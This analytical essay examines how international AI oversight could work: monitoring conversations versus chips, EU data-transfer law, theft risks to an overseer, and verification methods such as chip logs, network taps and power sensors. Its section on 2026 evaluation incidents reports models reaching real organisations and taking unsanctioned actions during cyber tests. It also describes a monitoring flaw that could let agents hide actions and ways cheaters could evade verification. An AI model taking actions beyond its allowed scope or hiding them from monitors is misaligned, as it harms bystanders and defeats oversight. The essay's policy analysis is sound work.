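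The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. A company that only declines to answer a question can tolerate a million mistakes, but a police force can't. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions a policy of locking up anybody with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. In this example, that would include everyone still under suspicion after one review, 12,000 of them innocent. He suggests a milder version in which only people on a list of suspects wear the tags.

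### What European law allows

A central overseer would also have to obtain the conversations legally. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU. A company can send the data if the European Commission has decided that the receiving country protects personal data adequately. Otherwise, the company can use safeguards such as standard contract terms, but it must check that the country's laws do not make those safeguards ineffective. The GDPR also allows exceptions, such as for explicit consent or important public interests, but regulators do not accept them as a basis for routine mass transfers.

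The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decisions about the United States in 2015 and 2020, in cases that began with complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. The court's test is whether American protection is "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU. Much of the dispute concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with help from American companies and without individual warrants.

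The EU and the US made a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in 2023. Wery (2025), in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, reports that the EU's General Court upheld it on 3 September 2025. Philippe Latombe, the French politician who had challenged it, appealed to the Court of Justice. Scott (2026), in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, explains that the US government answered European worries about mass surveillance with an executive order rather than a law. A president can change an executive order without Congress, so Europeans have to trust each new president to honor it.

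In 2026, the US Supreme Court added to the doubts with *Trump v. Slaughter*, which ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that makes American companies keep their promises under the framework. noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling has major implications for the framework. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that EU and US officials disagree with noyb. Neither side is neutral, since the officials want to keep the framework and noyb wants to end it. The European courts will probably decide.

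The court has already objected to intelligence agencies that select their targets, so it would be unlikely to welcome a system that scanned everyone. Its objection seems sincere rather than a pretext for keeping American companies out, because in 2014 it also struck down an EU law that made telephone and internet companies keep records of nearly everybody's communications, though several European governments have since kept trying to store such records.

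The law leaves some room for emergencies. In 2020 the Court of Justice accepted that a government facing a serious threat to national security could order companies to keep everyone's communication records for a limited time, under independent review. A government with good evidence of an imminent AI attack might rely on this ruling, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent system. It also covers records of who contacted whom, which reveal less than the full text of people's conversations with an AI.

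### Why local storage does not keep foreign authorities out

A government cannot fully protect its citizens' data just by requiring companies to store it within the country. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains that the American CLOUD Act of March 2018 lets US authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even if the data is stored abroad. The Act settled a dispute in which Microsoft had refused to hand over emails from a server in Ireland. The authorities need a warrant or another legal order, so the Act does not allow them to scan everybody's data.

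On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft France executives. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that they were asked about data from UGAP, the body that buys services for schools, town halls and local administrations. A senator asked Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the data would never go to American authorities without French consent. Carniaux, who was under oath, replied "No, I cannot guarantee" that, according to All About Industries' *Microsoft confirms US access to EU data even with local hosting*. He was describing what the law could require, so his answer is not evidence that Microsoft had ever handed over such data.

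An American order for data applies to the company, wherever its machines are. An investigator could serve a warrant on Microsoft's head office in Washington State, and an engineer there could copy a file from a server in Marseille over the company's network. No American official would have to enter France or get a French judge's approval. The GDPR generally recognises a foreign order like this only if it is based on an international agreement, so the company might have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

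Customers who keep their own encryption keys protect their stored files, but usually not the conversations that an AI model has to read. A country could avoid the problem by having a local company with no American business run a downloaded model. This would protect its citizens better from the American authorities, but not from their own. Switching to Chinese suppliers would not solve the problem, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

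The same problem would affect an international overseer. If it stored the world's conversations on a cloud company's servers, the government with jurisdiction over that company might be able to demand them, whatever the overseer had promised its members.

### Watching chips instead of people

Supporters of central oversight can avoid most of these difficulties by monitoring computing power instead of individuals. Large data centres are few, and five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the UN figure in The Straits Times. If a detector with the same 0.1 per cent error rate monitored 2,000 large data centres, it would produce about two false alarms, and inspectors could visit both without anyone having to read users' conversations. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, wants companies to be able to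 show which software their machines run while keeping users' activity hidden even from the companies themselves. Stanger says Apple's Private Cloud Compute already makes this kind of check possible for consumers.

This is a good answer for frontier training as long as it requires many chips. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40 per cent of that in use. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the size above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, would therefore take about 290 chips for 100 days. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given model each year, 16 chips would be enough in a little over four years, and the proposed treaty would let people keep up to 16 outside monitored facilities. The overseer would then have to lower the limit and start inspecting small firms and hobbyists, or accept that it could no longer prevent such models.

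A control system would at least gain time. Dangerous abilities would probably appear first in the largest models, where the overseer could see them. Defenders could then repair software or develop vaccines in the years before small groups caught up. How much this helps depends on whether defences can spread as fast as cheap training does.

Open-weight models create a harder problem, because using a model takes far less computing power than training it. Stanger describes a chip from Nvidia and Microsoft, due in laptops in autumn 2026, that can run a model with 120 billion weights. She calls such a model close to frontier capability, which may be generous, since the largest models have trillions of weights. But a less capable model could still help a criminal, and monitoring data centres would not reveal what people did with a model on their own laptops.

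An overseer could instead test each model before its developer publishes the weights, and block the release of dangerous ones. It would deal with a few developers and collect no data on users. But it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded, and the approach would fail if one country allowed releases that others had blocked. To stop misuse after release, the overseer would need software or a backdoor in every personal computer, which brings back the false alarms and the fear of foreign control.

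For models that companies run themselves, Stanger suggests asking users to prove who and where they are before they can use the most dangerous capabilities, and leaving everything else, such as recipes, open. A biologist, for example, would have to show identification to get help with pathogens. The owner of a downloaded model could remove the check.

The overseer can also look for the materials an attacker would need. Bostrom, for example, has proposed having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own the machines that make it. A person could still plan a pathogen in private with an open model but would have to order the DNA from a company that checks its customers. This would not help against a cyberattack, which needs only a computer.

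A government that refuses oversight to protect its citizens' privacy should still be willing to accept checks such as chip counts, which contain no personal data, and lists of DNA orders, which contain very little. If it also refuses chip counts, privacy is probably not its main objection.

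## The overseer as a target for theft and spying

Even an overseer that learned nothing about ordinary users would hold secrets belonging to the developers it supervised. A spy who wants every leading AI model today has to break into several companies. If one body kept copies of all the models, a single break-in would be enough, and intelligence services would have more reason to attack that body than any one company. Baker and colleagues favour verification but warn that, without restraint, it could compromise sensitive information and centralise information and power. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose.

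An overseer could fail in three ways. Outsiders could break in, its staff could leak, or its tests could themselves harm somebody.

A developer might worry about theft even if the overseer has better security. Suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance per year of having their model stolen. The overseer holds copies of all five models and has a 5 per cent chance of a break-in, which would expose them all.

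| | No overseer | Overseer holds copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that thieves get a given developer's model | 10% | 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5% |
| Average number of models stolen per year | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Chance of losing all five in one year | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 20 |

Although the overseer is twice as secure as any developer, it makes theft more likely because it gives thieves a second place to steal each model from. It could make up for this by forcing developers to improve their security. If it cut each developer's risk from 10 per cent to just over 5 per cent, the chance of losing a given model would return to 10 per cent. The chance of losing all five at once would still be about 5 per cent.

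### Break-ins

In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers in The Hague. They had parked a hire car at the hotel next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, had been analysing the nerve agent from the Salisbury attack. According to the Dutch government, the officers planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory that tests samples for the OPCW. Russia denied the accusations.

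Russia tried to spy on the OPCW while it was a member, so membership does not stop a state from spying on an inspectorate. The attempt failed because the host country's intelligence service was watching. An AI overseer would need similar protection, and members that distrusted its host country would worry about what that country's intelligence service could see. If the overseer held model weights, a theft would also be more serious than one from the OPCW, whose files were not themselves a weapon.

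In *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. They also described five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. They judged that developers could not yet reach that level and would need help from national security agencies. They advised developers to keep copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access to them. An overseer with its own copies would increase both the number of systems holding the weights and the number of people with access.

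The danger has grown since then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Mythos as capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. Starting in April, the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

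Evaluators have far fewer people to spare. METR may be the closest thing AI has to a shared inspectorate, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all opened their internal models to it in early 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR (2026) later disclosed two security failures. In March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May attackers probed its systems, possibly seeking access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had mistakenly left a way into a database containing some results from sensitive models, but it found no sign that the attackers had discovered this.

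METR keeps sensitive material behind information barriers. These limited the loss when attackers stole a researcher's key in March, because that researcher had no access to the sensitive material. In May, however, sensitive results had ended up in a database meant for ordinary ones, so the barriers worked only for material that had been sorted correctly. METR has since hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer.

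### Leaks by staff

Better computer security does less to stop people who are allowed to see the secrets. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium-enrichment consortium of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He took centrifuge designs that later helped Pakistan build its bomb. The case shows how a shared project can lose its secrets through a contractor's employee, although Urenco was not an inspectorate.

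The IAEA tries to limit what its inspectors could leak. Its standard inspection agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, lets it require only the information it needs and share the details only with staff who need them for their work. A state can refuse individual inspectors. It can also keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors can read them but not take them away.

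These rules reduce the damage one person can do, but following them does not prove that nobody has leaked information. Iranian officials have accused the agency of passing the names of nuclear scientists to Iran's enemies. They have not publicly proved the claim, and the agency would struggle to disprove it. An AI overseer would have the same difficulty, but its staff could not take the model itself if they never had a copy of the weights.

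### The testing incidents of 2026

Tests can also do damage without any theft. To measure how well a model could carry out cyberattacks, testers often switch off the filters that normally block them and have the model attack a simulated network. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real organisations during tests run by the same company, Irregular.

Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company stopped all cyber evaluations that day and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several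 hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth case, from January, found in transcripts that the first search had missed. By then the company had resumed external cyber evaluations under new conditions. It asked testers to block internet access by default, check the environment before each evaluation, tell the model what was off limits and monitor it in real time.

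OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had entered a real website during Irregular's tests, and blamed a misconfigured environment. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Meta's model had also compromised an outside organisation. Google had known about its own model's incidents since July, but The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that it confirmed them only in September, after an article in the *Wall Street Journal*. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) adds that Google had not thought they required public disclosure.

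In a separate incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given models internet access to make a test realistic, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm.

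Most of the public explanations of who was responsible come from the companies and testers themselves, and each had a reason to present its own part favourably.

- **Anthropic** blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular but said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. By the end of August it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness.
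- **Irregular** admitted that it had given a fictional target the name of a real domain and had unintentionally left internet access available. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the case revealed nothing particularly notable about any one model's behaviour.
- **Google** said its model had stopped by itself each time, and denied that the incidents showed misalignment.
- **AISI** accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved. It also said it had lacked monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and had not told the models how they could use the internet.

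METR agreed to review Anthropic's incidents, which should provide a more impartial account. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that the review was under way.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's four cases as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. That reading supports the objection to a central overseer, since mistakes by one tester affected four developers. But the shared tester, Irregular, also helped spread the warning. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used its own tester, the others might not have checked so soon.

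Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems or leaked their data. The incidents show that outside testing can endanger bystanders, but they are not evidence that testers lose the models entrusted to them. Irregular usually has two or three days to complete its tests, so commercial haste could have contributed to its incidents. Haste is a less likely explanation for AISI's case, because AISI is a public body with no product to release.

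### Why refusing oversight does not keep models safe

Supporters of oversight can reply that developers' own security failed in the same months. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during the company's own evaluation (OpenAI, 2026). In April, Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic was investigating claims that members of a private online forum had gained access to its unreleased model through a system for outside vendors (*Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*). A developer that refuses an overseer can still be breached through its own contractors, employees and test environments.

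This reply refutes the claim that models are safe as long as developers keep them to themselves, but it does not show that adding an overseer is harmless. In the worked example, the developers already had weaker security than the overseer, and extra copies of the models still raised the risk. The Mythos case can also support the case against an overseer, because an outside evaluator needs access much like a vendor's.

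The case for oversight is stronger if it makes developers more secure, and some evidence suggests it can. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each had a researcher examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The Straits Times article *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Nobody knows how much the review lowered the risk of theft, so it doesn't show whether an overseer would halve that risk, as the example requires. However, the evaluators did not need a copy of a model to find the flaw.

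### Keeping the models with their developers

An overseer can reduce the risk by holding less. Each way of doing so makes it more dependent on the developer.

| Design | What a thief could take from the evaluator | Cost in independence |
|---|---|---|
| A central body holds the weights | Complete copies of every model | Lowest, because it can keep testing without the developer's help |
| The evaluator uses models remotely | Use of the models until someone cancels the key, and stored results | The developer chooses which version to provide and can end access |
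| The evaluator works on the developer's premises | Mainly what its staff remember and any reports they take away | The developer supplies the equipment and can watch the work |
| Several evaluators each know a part | One part of the secrets | Only the developer can see everything |

**Remote access** would have prevented the worst loss in the worked example, because a developer can cancel a stolen key but cannot take back a stolen file. But the evaluator may not be testing the version customers will use. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI found a general way around its safeguards in six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

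Testing on the premises can give evaluators a closer look while letting them keep less material. During the review at OpenAI, the company accompanied the two researchers and gave them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed.

Evaluators can work on the premises without such strict limits on publication. Anthropic, for example, has no veto over the findings of METR's on-site team. Keeping evaluators out of the building also does not make them more independent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

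Dividing developers' secrets among several evaluators could prevent one break-in from exposing them all. Suppose five evaluators each held one developer's secrets, and each had an independent 5 per cent risk of a break-in, the same as one central store. The chance of at least one break-in would rise to about 23 per cent, but the chance of losing all the secrets would fall from 5 per cent to about 1 in 3 million. The average loss would be the same, so the arrangement mainly protects against losing everything at once. The evaluators would also find it harder to compare developers or notice a danger common to all of them. Dividing the work by subject has a different drawback, because a cyber specialist and a biologist might each see only half of the evidence of a danger.

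A developer can also choose evaluators that depend on it for business. Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

An overseer has little reason to keep its own copy of a model's weights for most tests of what the model can do. It would have more reason if it expected developers to substitute a different model or withdraw access during a dispute. A law could reduce both risks by giving evaluators the right to enter a developer's premises, test the released version and publish their conclusions, while the weights stayed where they were. A developer that feared only theft should find such a law easier to accept than a central store of weights. If the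 developer also refused tests in its own building on its own machines, it would probably be trying to protect something besides the weights.

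## Ways to check compliance without revealing secrets

Engineers are trying to design checks that would show an inspector whether a developer has broken a rule while revealing very little else. How well such checks work depends on the rule. One example is a ban on undeclared training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A developer may train a model that large but has to tell an inspectorate first. The example is realistic, because *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international agreements and lists bans that begin anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

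### The size of a secret run

In training, a chip such as the H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁹, so it takes about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. The power figures below use Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts (MW).

| Chips used | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Power |
|---|---|---|
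| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 1,000 MW |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100 MW |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 10 MW |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1 MW |

A company that has truthfully declared its 100,000 chips would struggle to hide a training run among its other work. It would have to take every chip away from its customers for a month, or a tenth of them for most of a year, and then explain what it had used them for.

Hiding a run gets easier as companies buy more chips. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of chips' working time, the owner of 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, which would need 19 months to finish the run. The owner of a million chips could hide the work of 50,000 and finish in 58 days.

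Baker and colleagues break verification down into four claims that an inspector has to confirm:

1. The operator really did the work it declared.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no undeclared data centres or large collections of chips.

Anyone cheating will target the claim that the inspector checks least well, so better checks on the other three add little. For the example rule, the third and fourth claims matter most. The first also matters, because an operator could report a month of training as a month of weather forecasting.

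Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to confirm these claims. Each layer could in principle check an agreement by itself if fully built, so the others would still work if one failed.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips that record and sign what they run | Closest view of the computation | Vulnerable to skilled attackers; may require new chips |
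| Network taps | Devices that log data passing between machines | Can work with existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Measurements such as power use, combined with re-running declared work | Can work with existing chips | Imprecise; needs a separate trusted set of computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report violations | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
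| Interviews | Staff who contradict each other or lie badly | Simple, with precedents | Good liars may escape |
| National intelligence | Spying by member states | Can work without consent | Hostile, and hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues expect the three layers that rely on people to give some assurance with little preparation. They think a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them.

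### Counting chips and visiting sites

The simplest check is an inventory that lists every AI chip with its serial number, owner and location. The inspector learns how much computing power each owner has and where it is, but nothing about what the chips are doing. New chips are fairly easy to add to the list, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart.

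A developer could avoid checks on its own chips by renting someone else's. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large run, and cloud companies would check for that notice before providing the machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer. It rates such audits as relatively invasive, unlike location checks based on response times. It adds that governments could test both methods on export controls before relying on them in a wider agreement.

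An inventory is reliable only if operators declare their chips accurately, so inspectors would visit data centres and compare serial numbers with the list. They would need to check only a random sample. If an operator had secretly moved 10,000 of its 100,000 chips elsewhere, an inspector who looked for 50 chips at random would have a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras and guarded exits could then help detect whether chips moved between visits.

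Inspectors can do all of this with existing technology. They would see the layout of the building and its cooling equipment, but wouldn't need to see code, data or model weights. Without that access, they couldn't tell whether the chips were training a secret model or answering customers' questions.

### Logs signed by the chips

Each chip could log the programs it runs and sign every entry with its built-in secret key. To protect the code, the log would contain only a hash of each program, which is a short string of characters calculated from the program's file. Changing the file would produce a different hash, but nobody could reconstruct the file from the hash.

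An inspector might learn from these logs that 100,000 chips ran the same unknown program for all of June, and could ask the operator to explain it. Deleting those entries would leave a month-long gap. But even with complete logs, an operator might disguise a model's weights as another kind of data, and engineers don't yet have a reliable way to detect this.

The method depends on secure boot, a feature that allows a chip to start only with approved basic software. An operator who could replace that software could make the chip sign false entries. A limited version of signed logs already exists as open-source software, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist a capable state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the underlying security features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and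 replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government that suspects foreign chips contain backdoors would also have little reason to trust the logs they produced.

### Watching the links between machines

Engineers can avoid trusting the chips by monitoring or limiting the connections between them. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge updates, while chips that answer questions in text send out very little data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and only slow ones to the outside.

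One pod working alone would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. To go faster, pods would have to share updates. If each pod's outside connection were limited to one megabyte a second, it could carry roughly 250,000 fragments of text each second. But a full update to a model with a trillion weights is about two terabytes, so sending it once would take 23 days. Training requires many thousands of updates. Developers have learned to compress updates and send them less often, so inspectors would have to set the limit with a wide margin.

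With this method, inspectors see the wiring but none of the code. They could use cameras and surprise visits to catch an operator that added a cable or changed a network switch. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs only minor changes to existing technology and is one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon. A commercial drawback is that the limit might also prevent a pod from serving images or video. A developer would have to do its declared training in other halls, which would need different checks.

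Network taps would record traffic instead of limiting it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world:

- It calculates a hash of all the data entering or leaving, and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator keeps the data.
- The inspector later picks hashes at random. For each one, the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
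- The facility checks whether the declared work would have produced that data, without showing the data to the inspector.

The operator might worry that the device would also leak secrets. The design therefore splits the beam of light that carries the hashes, so the operator can confirm that nothing else reaches the inspector. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other made.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if an operator misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it. But a stolen or secret model could be a much smaller share of the traffic. Two terabytes of model weights would pass through one 100-gigabit connection in under three minutes. If a data centre kept ten such connections full for a month, the weights would make up about six millionths of the data, and inspectors would need roughly half a million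 challenges of equal size for the same chance of catching the transfer. An operator could also keep the secret model inside the building and send out only its answers, which contain far less data.

Nobody has built a secure network tap yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Taps between chips would reveal more about the computation, but they are harder to make. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* says it is still unclear whether the light would need amplifying after the tap splits it and whether factories could produce enough of the equipment. It recommends starting with a demonstration on machines that only serve users.

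### Measuring power use

Some of the best experimental evidence so far comes from electrical sensors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or running a finished model (inference). It then flagged anything that looked different, although it had been given no examples of training.

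The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When short bursts of training alternated with permitted work, it detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a run of 10²⁶ operations would affect thousands of chips for weeks. More seriously, the method relies on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of reference recordings, the program missed one of the disguised runs entirely and gave no warning. Testing it on an obvious example of training would not have revealed the problem.

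The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator that adjusts its disguise to defeat the detector. Kimpson reports that detectors in two other experiments from 2026 identified ordinary training with about 97 or 98 per cent accuracy but did worse against some unfamiliar disguises. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, though an additional test restored it to at least 98 per cent. In Rahman and Tajdari's, it fell to 43 per cent.

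Power sensors don't reveal code or data to the inspector, but they do show when the chips are busy, which an army might want to conceal. They would be most useful in a data centre that had declared it would run only inference. If the data centre were also allowed to train small models, a sign of training would not prove a violation.

### Repeating part of the work

An inspector can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspector picks some of these intervals at random, starts from the saved copy, repeats the calculations with the same code and data, and compares the result with the next copy. The results rarely match exactly, because chips can add numbers in a slightly different order each time. *PoTS* (2025), a method for catching hidden backdoors during training, handles this by measuring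 how much repetitions of an honest run differ and flagging only larger differences.

If a developer divides a declared run of 10²⁶ operations into 10,000 intervals and fakes 5 per cent of them, an inspector who repeats 100 intervals at random has a 99.4 per cent chance of choosing at least one fake. Repeating them takes 1 per cent of the original computation, which 1,000 chips could do in 29 days.

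An inspector could also expose a false cover story by repeating the work an operator claims to have done. If an operator claimed that its chips had spent June forecasting the weather, it would have to supply the forecasting program and its results. A careful cheat might run the forecasts in one week and claim that they took four. To catch this, the inspector would need to estimate how long the work should take on those chips and notice that the claimed time was suspiciously long.

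To check compliance, the inspector's machines need access to the developer's code, data and weights, but the inspector doesn't need to see them. Baker and colleagues suggest a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides guard. The inspector would supply and run the machines, while the developer would control the room around them and check everything and everyone leaving it, so that only a short verdict came out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and protect together. Rivals have not yet built such a facility, and researchers still need better ways to detect saved copies that a cheat has made up instead of computing.

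### Confidential computing and cryptographic proofs

Confidential computing could reduce the need for a guarded room. It uses hardware that lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing that data to each other. A developer could supply the encrypted records of its training run, and an inspector could supply a program that adds up the operations. After both had examined the program, the chip would run it and release a signed answer, such as "below 10²⁶ operations".

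The technology already works commercially. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test a model confidentially, in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the technology is unlikely to be secure against everything a state could do. A hostile government with the chip in its own building can attack the hardware directly, and might read the inspector's tests or forge the answer. The answer also covers only the records the developer supplied, so inspectors would need another method to find a run with no records.

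Zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on mathematics instead of secure hardware, let someone prove that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the data in it. In theory, a developer could prove the size of its training run while keeping the model and training data secret. For large models, though, producing a proof takes many times more computation than the calculation itself. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats these proofs as a backup "if and when they mature". Its main plan is to collect evidence with network taps and check random samples on isolated computers.

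### Whistleblowers and spies

A secret training run needs people as well as chips. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. If only 30 knew, it would be 26 per cent. A government would choose loyal people for a secret project and watch them closely, so the real chance could be lower.

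An agreement could encourage employees to report violations by offering rewards and anonymity. It could also give them regular private meetings with inspectors, so that nobody would stand out by asking for one. To protect other secrets, the inspectors would ask only about a short list of possible violations. Inspectors could also interview engineers separately about what the chips did in a given month and compare their answers. Both methods could start soon, but they will become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people need to know what the chips are doing.

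National intelligence agencies can look for violations without anyone's permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations this way. Smaller countries would have to rely on what the United States or China told them, although those two would each have a strong interest in catching the other. Intelligence can also strengthen other checks. For example, if a government hid a data centre from satellites by building it under water, it might have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and agencies could watch those companies.

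### Access instead of technology

In their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart concluded that governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon, by using physical access where the technology was not ready. For example, they thought secure location checks built into chips were at least two years away, while inspectors could start counting chips immediately.

Two years later, Nvidia's tracking software is in use, but it is meant to catch smugglers. A government that owns the chips and wants to deceive a treaty partner would be harder to catch. Experts still disagree about whether hardware could ever stop such a government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates of what it would take that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

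Governments fear giving access most, yet the ways to check compliance available now mostly involve foreign inspectors, informers or spies. Network taps that send out only hashes would expose much less, but so far they have only been designed, not built.

Counting chips, installing cameras and limiting the connections between pods would reveal little about a developer's code or methods. These checks would reveal where data centres are, but rivals can already see most large ones from space. The United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear bases were. Inspectors would see far more of a developer's secrets if they needed to know what a program does. The example rule might therefore be fairly safe to check in data centres that only serve users, but checking one that trains large models would require either a trusted cluster or a high degree of trust between the parties.

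### Hidden chips and secret sites

These checks all work best on chips the inspector knows about, and a new inventory would start with gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think inspectors could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as an H100 and in one place, they could complete the example run in three days. They probably belong to many owners, but a cheat would need only a tenth of them to finish the run in a month.

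Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a computer program identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a small building, while one with 1,000 can use the same equipment as a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to deliberately hide a site with 100,000 chips, but they can't rule it out. They say that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

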